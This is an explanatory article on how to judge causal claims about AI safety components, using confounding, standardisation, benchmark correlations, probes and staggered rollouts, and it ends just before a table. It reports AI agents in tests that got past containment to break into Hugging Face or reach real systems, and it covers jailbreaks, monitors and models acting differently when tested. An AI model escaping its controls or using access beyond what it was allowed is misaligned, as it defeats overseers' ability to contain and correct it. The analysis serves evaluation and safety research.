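# Causal and correlational evidence about safety components in AI systems

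## What it means to say that a component makes a system safe

An AI system such as a chatbot consists of a trained model and the software around it. Developers add parts to the system, or stages to its training, to reduce harmful output, such as directions for building a weapon or abuse aimed at the user. A safety component is any separable part of an AI system that someone credits with making it safer.

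Saying that a component makes a system safe is a causal claim. A company that says its filter keeps a chatbot safe means that the chatbot would behave worse without the filter, which is a stronger claim than that the chatbot has a filter and behaves well. Evaluators and regulators act on such claims when they decide which components a developer must keep. Epidemiologists and economists have studied for decades what evidence causal claims need, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods.

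### Four sorts of component

- An external safeguard is a separate program outside the model. A homework helper for schools may pass every answer through a filter that holds back sexual content.
- An instruction is text that the developer places ahead of the user's message. A bank might open every conversation by telling its assistant not to recommend particular shares.
- A training ingredient is a dataset or a stage of training. A developer might add several thousand sample conversations in which the assistant declines to help someone track a former partner.
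- An internal part lies within the trained model. Researchers may find a pattern of internal numbers that grows strong whenever a customer-service assistant declines to give out another customer's address, and credit that pattern with the declining.

A developer can quickly turn off its own filter or delete its own instruction. Removing a training ingredient means training the model again without it, because its examples shaped the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. Researchers can alter an internal part while the model runs, but they have to find it first, and no designer defined where it begins and ends.

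A language model computes its answer in layers, and each layer turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change with every input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations, such as whether a request is harmful. Steering means adding a chosen direction, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour in a particular way. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and researchers call it verbalised if the model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness complicates every study of safety components, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during the test than in ordinary use.

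### Three questions in one sentence

"The filter makes the chatbot safe" can stand for any of three statements:

- Chatbots that have the filter produce fewer harmful outputs than chatbots that lack it.
- Putting the filter on a chatbot lowers its rate of harmful outputs.
- This particular answer, which was harmless, would have been harmful without the filter.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges these kinds of questions in a hierarchy, often called the ladder of causation. Its levels are association, intervention and counterfactual, which he matches to seeing, doing and imagining. The hierarchy is useful because answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. For example, sales records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. However many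 of these records a shop has, they are not enough to show what would happen if it doubled the price of toothpaste, since customers may have faced quite different conditions when the price rose before.

Let A be 1 if a system has the component and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if an output is harmful and 0 otherwise. P(Y = 1 | A = 1) is the share of outputs that are harmful among systems that happen to have the component. P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) is the share that would be harmful if somebody put the component into every system under study. The word "do" marks an intervention, in which a person sets whether systems have the component and measures what changes, instead of recording which systems already have it.

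Writers easily slip from one level to another. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sorted 186 claims from 50 papers by the level of the evidence and the level of the wording. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They inferred the level of the wording from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely, so the figure reflects ambiguous writing more than mistaken findings.

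### Potential outcomes and the average effect

In *Causal Inference*, a textbook for the health and social sciences, Hernán and Robins (2020) define a treatment's effect on a case by comparing the outcome Y(1) that would follow with the treatment to the outcome Y(0) that would follow without it. The treatment has an effect on that case if the two differ. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) restates Pearl's whole ladder in terms of them. Because a patient either receives the treatment or does not, the investigator sees only one of the two outcomes.

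Investigators therefore usually try to estimate the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over a stated population. This is an estimand, the exact quantity a study is meant to measure, stated before the method of measuring it. If Y = 1 for a harmful output, a component that reduces harmful outputs has a negative average effect. Under the assumptions described later, the average effect can be estimated even though the individual effects cannot.

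A treatment can have an average effect of zero and still change what happens to individuals. Hernán and Robins list both potential outcomes, with and without a heart transplant, for twenty fictional relatives of Zeus. Ten would die if all had the transplant, and ten would die if none did. Yet the transplant kills six people who would otherwise have lived and saves six who would otherwise have died. An instruction given to a chatbot could similarly prevent some harmful answers and cause as many others, and a comparison of overall rates would show no difference.

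In the same family, heart transplants are associated with death even though they have no average effect on it. Thirteen of the twenty members receive a transplant, and seven of those thirteen die. Three of the other seven die. The operation looks dangerous because the doctors gave hearts more often to the sicker patients. Of those who had the transplant, 69% were in critical condition beforehand, compared with 43% of the others.

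### A filter and a confounder

Suppose an analyst collects 2,000 prompts (the messages users type) sent to chatbots from many developers. Half went to well-trained models and half to poorly trained ones. Some of the chatbots had a filter.

| Kind of model | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 800 prompts, 2% harmful outputs (16) | 200 prompts, 4% harmful outputs (8) |
| Poorly trained | 200 prompts, 20% harmful outputs (40) | 800 prompts, 40% harmful outputs (320) |
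| All | 1,000 prompts, 5.6% harmful outputs (56) | 1,000 prompts, 32.8% harmful outputs (328) |

The gap of 27.2 percentage points in the bottom row overstates the filter's effect. If the filter caused the whole gap, it would be removing more than four fifths of harmful outputs, but among models of the same kind it at most halves the rate. The gap is larger because, in this example, the developers who train their models well are also the ones who install filters. Training quality is a confounder, meaning a factor that influences both whether a component is present or active and the outcome, so that the two can be associated even if the component doesn't affect the outcome.

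To remove the influence of training quality, the analyst works out the rate for each kind of model separately and then averages the rates, giving each kind its share of all prompts. Hernán and Robins call this standardisation. With L for the kind of model, the formula is

P(Y = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = a, L = l) × P(L = l),

where the sum runs over the values l of L. Each kind of model received 1,000 of the 2,000 prompts, so each has a weight of one half. With the filter the result is (2% + 20%) / 2 = 11%, and without it (4% + 40%) / 2 = 22%. The gap is 11 points. The other 16.2 points of the original difference come from training quality.

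Confounding can also reverse the sign of an apparent effect. Suppose the four percentages in the table stay the same, but developers put filters mainly on their worst models, so that 200 prompts to well-trained models and 800 to poorly trained ones pass through a filter, and the remaining prompts do not. The crude rates are then 16.4% with the filter and 11.2% without it. The filter appears harmful even though it still halves the rate for each kind of model. The same problem arises with aspirin, which doctors prescribe more often to people at high risk of dying from heart disease.

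Even the corrected figure depends on the mix of models. The filter lowers the rate of harmful outputs by 2 points on well-trained models and by 20 points on poorly trained ones. If well-trained models received nine in ten prompts, the standardised rates would be 3.8% with the filter and 7.6% without it. The gap would shrink to 3.8 points, but the ratio would stay at one half. Someone who wants to know how many harmful outputs a filter prevents needs the difference. The ratio alone can mislead badly when the harm is rare, because a cut from three outputs in a million to one in a million is a reduction of two thirds but prevents only two harmful outputs per million.

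The calculation is correct only if training quality is the only factor that affects both whether a system has a filter and how often it produces harmful outputs. If developers who install filters are also quicker to close abusive users' accounts, part of the 11 points is due to those closures. Pearl discusses this arrangement, in which one factor affects both cause and outcome, and points out that the data can neither refute nor support the assumption that there is no other such factor. The analyst has to defend that assumption from knowledge of how developers behave.

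### What a causal reading takes for granted

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the measured quantity to equal the causal effect claimed. The filter example needs five.

The intervention has to be well defined. Hernán and Robins imagine two worlds in which Zeus gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. He exercises less in one and eats more in the other, and he has a fatal heart attack in only one of them, so "the effect of gaining 20 kilograms" has no single value. "The effect of safety training" also has no single value until somebody specifies which examples the developer used, at what stage, and what the model would have trained on otherwise. Complete precision is neither possible nor necessary. For example, nobody specifies which direction a runner should go around the park, because experts agree that it makes no difference, though they could be wrong.

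Which cases receive the component must be independent of whatever else affects the outcome, at least among cases that are alike in the factors the analyst has measured. An evaluator can ensure this by tossing a coin to decide which prompts pass through the filter, apart from chance imbalances that shrink as the number of prompts grows. An analyst who only observes the system can neither ensure this independence nor verify it, because verifying it would require outcomes that nobody saw.

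Units must not affect one another. If Hera's new heart upsets Zeus so much that he does not survive his own operation, the effect of a transplant on Zeus depends on whether Hera received one. The same problem arises when chatbots exchange messages. A filter on one chatbot changes what the next one reads, so the second chatbot's outputs depend on a component it does not have.

Every group that the analyst weights must include models with a filter and models without one. If no poorly trained model had a filter, one cell of the table would be empty, and no formula could supply the missing value. The analyst can at least check this assumption by looking for empty cells.

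Finally, the intervention must act only through its target. Suppose a filter delays every answer by several seconds, and impatient users leave before sending a second request. Harmful outputs per user would fall even if the filter never blocked anything. The delay is part of the effect if the claim is that installing the product reduces harm, but it is a rival explanation if the claim is that the filter works because it recognises harmful text.

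Interpretability researchers rarely set out such conditions in one place. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), which urges them to do so, reports that two coders examined 30 interpretability papers and found none with a dedicated section on identification assumptions. The coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, and the sample was hand-picked, so the result cannot show how common the omission is across the field. A smaller audit of ten papers included searches of the main text and found that six discussed their assumptions in part, but none had a dedicated section on them.

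### What is unusual about software

An evaluator of an AI system can give the same prompt to the same model with and without a safety component, so differences between prompts cannot explain a difference between the outputs. This comes close to a comparison that medical researchers cannot make, between how a treated patient fared and how the same patient would have fared without the treatment.

Medicine has a weaker version of this design, the crossover experiment, in which one person receives both treatments in turn. Hernán and Robins require three conditions for estimating an individual effect this way: nothing carries over from one period to the next, the effect doesn't change with time, and neither does the untreated outcome. They consider the first condition implausible for the treatments they study. The design of a model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations almost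 guarantees all three. A commercial chatbot may not meet them if it stores notes about its users or the company updates it between the two runs.

An evaluator who runs each prompt both with and without a component can count how many harmful outputs the component prevents and how many it causes. Testing the two conditions on separate groups of prompts gives only the overall rates. If those rates are 11% with the component and 22% without it, the component could be preventing 11 harmful outputs per 100 prompts and causing none, or preventing 22 and causing 11 new ones.

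Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a harmful answer one time and a harmless one the next, even if the system hasn't changed. A difference between one answer with the component and one without it may therefore be due to chance. Hernán and Robins allow for random outcomes in people too. Their example patient, Zeus, might have a 90% chance of dying with the transplant and a 10% chance without it. An evaluator can repeat each prompt many times with and without the component and compare how often the answers are harmful, or make the program reuse the same random draws in both conditions.

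Two of the five assumptions can still fail under these favourable conditions. The first is that the intervention is well defined. "Without the instruction" may mean that the space before the user's message is blank or that it holds neutral text of the same length, and the model may respond differently to each. Choosing a replacement is even harder when the thing removed is an internal part of the model. The second assumption is that the intervention acts only through its target. A school's safety instruction may also say that the users are children. If harmful answers become more common when the instruction is removed, the cause may be the missing rule or the missing information about the users. Lin and Liu use the term "pathway exclusivity" for the corresponding condition inside a model. It requires that altering one part does not activate dormant circuits, which are groups of parts that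 perform a computation together but play no role in normal operation. An altered set-up can also look more like a test, in which case evaluation awareness will differ between the two runs.

It is debatable how far rerunning a system without a component shows whether a particular output would have differed. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about activations as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and ask for a model of what stays fixed when one part changes. This is a slight problem for an external filter, because the developer can keep the blocked draft and read what the user would have received, although the rest of the conversation would have gone differently after that message. The problem is serious for an internal component, because the second run shows only what the edited model produces, and a further argument is needed that the edit removed the component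 and changed nothing else.

### Necessary and sufficient

A component is necessary for a safe output, under stated conditions, if the output would not have been safe without it. Courts use the same idea when they ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's action. A component is sufficient, under stated conditions, if adding it makes an otherwise harmful output safe.

When a system has more than one safeguard, a safeguard can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose the school's homework helper has a filter against sexual content and has also been trained on examples of declining to produce it, and that either would stop a certain request. Each safeguard is then sufficient to stop that request, and neither is necessary. An evaluator who switches off only the filter sees no change and may wrongly conclude that the filter is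 useless, which is why studying several safeguards at once needs its own designs. It is also common for two safeguards to be necessary but not sufficient alone, as when one program labels harmful drafts and another withholds whatever carries the label.

Joshi and colleagues find the same gap in research on models' internal parts. When changing a set of parts shifts a model's behaviour, the experiment shows that the change is sufficient, on average, to produce the shift. Researchers often then call those parts *the* mechanism, which would require that the behaviour depends on them and that nothing else can produce it.

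Few real components are necessary or sufficient without exception, and the filter in the table is neither. This example assumes that the filter only blocks text, so it never turns a harmless output into a harmful one. Of every 100 prompts to the poorly trained models, 60 would lead to a harmless output with or without the filter, 20 lead to a harmless output only because of it, and 20 lead to a harmful output despite it. The filter is therefore necessary for 20 of the 80 harmless outputs, or one in four, and sufficient to stop 20 of the 40 outputs that would be harmful without it. On the well-trained models, it also stops half of the harmful outputs, but only one in 49 harmless outputs depends on it.

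## Comparing released models and deployed systems

The most common evidence about safety components comes from comparing released systems. An evaluator scores two models with different safeguards, or one product before and after an update, and attributes the difference in scores to the safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading AI systems released six months apart. Experts at the institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to get each system to answer requests connected with biological misuse. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a system's safeguards for many different requests. This took them 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second. The institute credits such progress to extra layers of safeguards at several companies, including new safety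 training, programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and quicker repair of known weaknesses. A UK government press release describes the gap as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

The second system was clearly harder for these experts to break, but the comparison cannot show how much each layer contributed. Two systems released on the same day might have differed almost as much, since the institute also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks work on some very recent systems. The first system took 10 minutes to break partly because the expert could find and apply a weakness that others had already published, whereas the second required a new one.

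### What differs along with the safeguard

Two released models rarely differ in one component alone. At least five other things tend to differ as well:

- Base capability: a more capable model may recognise a disguised harmful request more often, but it also knows more that could help an attacker.
- Training data: a developer who adds a safety dataset to a new model has usually changed much of the other data too.
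- Test harness: this is the software that runs the test, passes prompts to the model and decides which tools and notes it can use.
- Date: developers have had more time to repair weaknesses that were public before a newer model came out.
- Contamination: if the test questions or close copies of them were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory.

As in the filter example, such differences can exaggerate the safeguard's apparent effect or even reverse its sign.

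### Safety scores and general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety scores correlate with base capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have mean 0 and variance 1. A model's capability score is a weighted sum of its 12 rescaled scores, with weights chosen so that the sum varies as much as possible across models (the first principal component). This capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests.

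For each safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks), they computed the rank correlation between the safety score and the capability score across models. The correlation is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. On every benchmark, a higher safety score means safer behaviour.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
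|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Withstanding attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, three subjects | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

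Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety advances. For example, a developer could train a larger model, add a safety dataset at the same time, and credit the dataset with a rise in TruthfulQA scores that the extra size would have produced anyway.

The yardstick was the average correlation between two capability tests, 0.675. This makes the top three benchmarks look slightly more redundant than they are, because a composite of 12 tests is less noisy than any single test and so tends to correlate more strongly with other measures. The correlations also don't show that capability causes the safety scores. Developers with more computing power may also spend more on safety training. If so, part of the 0.82 correlation for ETHICS is due to that training.

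Work on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, shows that a measure can suit one study design and not another. The Brier score, a common measure, combines calibration with accuracy. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.955, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score therefore mostly reflects accuracy when used to compare different models, but it can still be useful for comparing two calibration techniques on a single model, whose accuracy hardly changes.

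The chat models in *Safetywashing*, such as Llama-2 and Mixtral, are now several generations old. Later studies also find that capability does not fully explain differences in safety results, but they do not find a single separate quality called safety. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), which is evidence against the idea that more capable models will resist misuse without further work.

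*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. It used a method from educational testing that gives the probability of a safe answer as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Among the 134 models with complete scores, one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in ability, and three explained 77%.

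The main factor was labeled refusal strictness. Models that declined more harmful requests also declined more harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 for the two most similar benchmarks. A safeguard can therefore improve a model's score on harmful requests by making the model more likely to refuse any request. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. It might still measure capability, because TruthfulQA is one of the two benchmarks that define it.

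Small samples of models can also produce misleading correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. With seven models, the results showed an apparent trade-off between correctly recognising harmless activity and not completing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the trade-off disappeared (a correlation of +0.02). Among random sets of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

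Scores can also be too high to distinguish models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on one benchmark of harmful requests, so an added safeguard could barely raise most models' raw scores.

### One model, two harnesses

An example from outside safety shows how much the harness matters. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs it, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses and described the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best score was 62.7% on the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% on a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

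The two best scores came from different settings for how long the model reasons. With the setting held at "high", the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. Since the model was the same, the harness caused the difference, though more than one of its features may have contributed.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a misleading comparison that appeared in many reports, including TNW's own. They compared Astra's 99.9%, achieved on a different harness, with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard one. This made the gap between the models 92.1 percentage points, when it is 54.9 with both on the standard harness.

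In a safety test, a poor harness can make a model look safer. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues used, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. If the harness loses the agent's notes halfway through, the agent may fail for that reason alone, and an evaluator might wrongly credit its safety training.

### Before and after an update

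Comparing a product with its earlier versions avoids many differences between developers, but other things change over time. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update released on 3 October 2025 reduced responses that fell short of the company's guidelines by 65% to 80%, compared with the version of 15 August. In actual use, OpenAI estimated a fall of 65% for conversations about severe mental health symptoms and about 80% for conversations that suggested emotional reliance on the chatbot. It also estimated a fall of 65% for conversations about suicide and self-harm, over a period in which it was introducing "additional safeguards and the improved model".

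Besides the new training, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It also published a more explicit description of how its models should behave. The post reports no comparison group of users who kept the old version over the same weeks, so it gives no direct estimate of what would have happened without the update.

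The measurement could also have changed. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it warned that small differences in how it detects such rare conversations can greatly alter the figures. For example, a chatbot might respond badly in 2% of mild cases and 10% of severe ones. If mild cases rose from half to three quarters of the conversations the detector picks out, the failure rate would fall by a third, from 6% to 4%, with no change in the chatbot.

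OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives stronger evidence because the company ran both versions on fixed tests, so changes in users, hotlines or break reminders cannot explain the differences in scores. Each score is the share of responses without disallowed content.

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
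| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Average of the nine other categories | 0.804 | 0.854 |

The largest gains came on the two new tests, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models handled badly. This selection favours a new model. If two equally good models each fail independently on 20 of every 100 prompts, a test made only of the first model's failures would give the first 0% and the second about 80%. Running the first model again corrects for failures that happened by chance, but not for those that reflect its particular weaknesses. OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so the score partly reflects how well the model learned the grading criteria.

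The nine other categories, which include hate, extremism and personal data, are a useful check because the update was not aimed at them. Eight of the nine improved, and their average score rose by 5 points. Scores on the older self-harm tests did not rise much more, by 5.9 and 8.5 points, but failures on those tests fell by 47% and 44%, compared with about a quarter for the nine other categories together. This pattern suggests a general improvement plus a further one for self-harm. Greater general capability is not an obvious cause of the general improvement, since accuracy on a test of factual questions fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44. A general increase in refusals could be the cause, but the addendum contains no test of how often each version refused harmless requests.

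Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 responses also preferred the new model to GPT-4o, and counted 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses. GPT-4o is an older model that differs from the new one in far more than its training on distress. All this evidence makes it likely that the October version handles such conversations better, but does not isolate the effect of the new training.

### Several measures after one incident

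The problem is worse when a company makes many changes in response to a failure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents of its own the same month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a mistake in a third party's test environment gave the models internet access.

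OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident lists nine kinds of measure:

- network and access protections
- confined execution of programs
- automated security testing
- better monitoring and alerts
- monitoring of the models' written reasoning
- changes to initial training
- changes to reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error to earn a reward
- alignment audits, which check whether models pursue the goals their developers intend
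- a central process for responding to incidents

According to Fortune (2026), the monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pause it if nobody resolves the alert in that time. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes Anthropic's similarly broad response, which included changes to containment, monitoring and the models themselves, new rules for outside testers, and the temporary reassignment of 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

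Nine measures that can each be present or absent allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. A comparison of OpenAI before and after its reforms covers two of them. Even if incidents became much rarer, restricted internet access could have had a large effect and the new training none, or the reverse. Two of the measures might also work only together.

The companies' explanations don't settle the matter either. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in how its models behave, and these problems need different remedies.

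Incident counts may also fall because both companies paused some training, which left fewer occasions for an incident to happen. Better monitoring may raise the counts by finding incidents that the company would previously have missed. If the true number falls from ten a month to five while the share that staff detect rises from 40% to 80%, the company records four a month both before and after. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says that it repaired training environments, expanded alignment training and added pre-release tests aimed directly at the behaviour involved. Its new models will therefore differ from the old ones in both their training and the tests they face.

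Introducing the measures one at a time would have made their effects easier to separate, but a company that has just learned that its agents broke into another firm has good reason not to delay any of them.

### Comparison groups and random assignment

In a staggered rollout, some users or regions receive a safeguard earlier than others, and those still waiting serve as a comparison group. The analyst subtracts the change in the waiting group from the change in the early group:

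effect = (early group after − early group before) − (waiting group after − waiting group before).

For example, a new filter reaches one region in March, and harmful outputs there fall from 40 to 24 per 100,000 conversations. In a region that doesn't have the filter yet, they fall from 50 to 40. Of the first region's reduction of 16, 10 may be due to something that affected both regions, such as a change in how people use the product. The filter's estimated effect is therefore a reduction of 6 per 100,000 conversations.

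This calculation assumes that both regions would have changed by the same amount without the filter. If they would have changed by the same proportion, the first region would have fallen by a fifth, from 40 to 32, and the filter's effect is a reduction of 8. Analysts can check whether the regions moved together in earlier months, but even a close match does not guarantee that they would have continued to. The design also fails if analysts use the filter's detector to judge what counts as harmful in only one region, or if troublesome users move to the region without the filter.

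OpenAI and Anthropic already stagger some releases by giving models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Those partners are a poor comparison for the general public, because the companies chose them and they may use the models differently. Choosing the rollout order by lottery would solve this, and everyone would eventually get the safeguard.

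A developer can also randomly assign individual users to a version with or without the safeguard, so that the two groups differ beforehand only by chance. This is an intervention, even though it takes place in ordinary use. Without random assignment, the cause of a difference between groups can be unclear. In laboratory studies by the UK AI Security Institute, novices who consulted a model more often were more likely to complete difficult biology tasks. The model may have helped them, or the more diligent novices may have both consulted it more and worked harder. The institute also uses randomised trials to study emotional dependence on AI, but these concern a model's effect on people rather than the effect of a safeguard.

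Even with random assignment, an abusive user whose requests are blocked may open a second account and land in the other group. Users who dislike the safeguard may leave, so the developer should count everyone it assigned, not only those who stayed. Measuring rare harms requires very large groups. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a group of one million weekly users would include about 1,500 such people. Withholding a safeguard from people in danger may also be hard to justify when the developer already has good reason to think it works.

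When researchers cannot assign safety components to systems, they adjust for the confounders they have measured. Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability by combining two knowledge tests into one score. They ranked the models on each measure, used the capability ranks to predict the ranks on two different safety tests, and correlated the parts of the safety ranks that capability did not predict. After this adjustment, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of jailbreak resistance across 19 models. Resampling the developers gave a wide interval, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests also measure compliance with harmful requests, so some agreement is expected.

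The adjustment for capability may be incomplete, because tests of knowledge can miss skill at using tools. Wang and colleagues also found that models from different developers differed in safety even at similar capability, but they say that "None of this is causal." Adjusting for capability can also hide part of the effect of safety training. If the training makes a model refuse some biology questions, it lowers the model's capability score, and holding that score fixed removes part of the training's effect from the comparison.

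### Uses that need no causal claim

A hospital choosing between two finished chatbots needs to know which one will behave better with its patients, whatever the reason. A correlation between test scores and later behaviour is enough for that if the hospital's patients and the chatbots resemble those in the study. Such correlations can change depending on which models are tested. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to do worse on a test of harmful choices in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models. In a larger set of 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, though the change may have been due to chance.

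Correlations also reduce the number of questions a test needs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered the full scores on several individual benchmarks from about ten well-chosen questions. They also detected some models that had been told to behave differently for a test, by looking for unusual patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions but passing hard ones. They caught at least 80% of the runs in which a model followed an instruction to act with extra caution on only some of the questions, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. An auditor can use this method without knowing why the pattern arose.

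Observational findings are also a good guide to which experiments to run. The UK AI Security Institute found that a model was much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. Both results come from the same model, so differences in base capability cannot explain the gap. The institute suggests that some monitoring programs cover only one category of request, and that categories with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend. A developer could test the first explanation by extending the same monitoring to another category and measuring whether the model becomes harder to jailbreak for those requests.

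## Reading a model's internal activations

Comparisons between released systems don't examine the models' internals. Researchers who can run a model themselves can record its activations and look for patterns that correlate with safe or unsafe behaviour. This evidence is still observational, because the researchers don't change the model.

### How a probe works

The simplest tool for this is the probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Building the most basic kind takes six steps:

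1. The researchers collect prompts and label each one 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is harmless.
2. They run each prompt through the language model and record the activations at one layer near the middle. This gives a list of numbers, x, for each token (a word or part of a word).
3. The probe multiplies each number in a list by its own weight and adds up the results. It averages these sums over the n tokens of the prompt, so the score is (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant.
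4. A training program adjusts w and b until harmful prompts get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
5. The researchers choose a threshold using a second set of prompts. The monitor will flag any prompt that scores above it.
6. They count missed attacks and false alarms on a third set, which shares no prompts with the other two.

A common measure of a probe's accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a prompt, so a probe with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms.

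### Readable information and used information

A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations at one layer contain enough information to predict the labels, but the model may not use that information. For example, after a chatbot reads an algebra question typed in capitals, a probe could probably detect the capitals, even if the chatbot would give the same answer without them.

The probe may also have learned something other than what its label suggests. Suppose a school's homework helper receives requests for sexual content mostly in slang and ordinary questions mostly in standard English. A probe that detects slang will do well on test prompts from the same school, so its accuracy on them cannot reveal that slang is a confounder in the training data.

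*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that directions in models' activations can predict a behaviour without affecting it. The study identified directions that predict capitulation, in which a model gives in and changes its answer, and then removed three of them. One direction, with a score of 0.632, predicted capitulation significantly better than chance, but removing it changed nothing. Removing another that scored 0.710 also changed nothing. Only removing the best predictor, which scored 0.778, reduced capitulation, by 4.8 percentage points. Better probes may therefore be more likely to find directions that affect behaviour, but three cases are too few to set a threshold.

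### Testing activation readings against experiments

Researchers also use tools that describe activations in words, and developers cite these descriptions in system cards, the reports they publish on how they tested a model. In *Would this change your answer?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools help predict what causes a model's behaviour. They built an automated pipeline called CHIVE, which finds causes by experiment, then checked whether an AI agent with access to activation readings could predict the results.

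CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, each time editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how much the rate of the behaviour changes. A separate judge rates how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

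In one experiment, 26 of 30 responses from Google's model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the numbers that a piece of code would produce. The code had two inputs called "max" and "min", which did not act as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference. The names therefore caused most of the errors, though the experiment does not show which internal parts of the model were involved.

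The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. After quality checks, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained. A predictor agent read the transcript of the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some versions of the agent could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

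- An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at a chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a small number of active features, each with a short label.

The table shows each agent's AUROC, here the probability that it rated a random true claim above a random false one.

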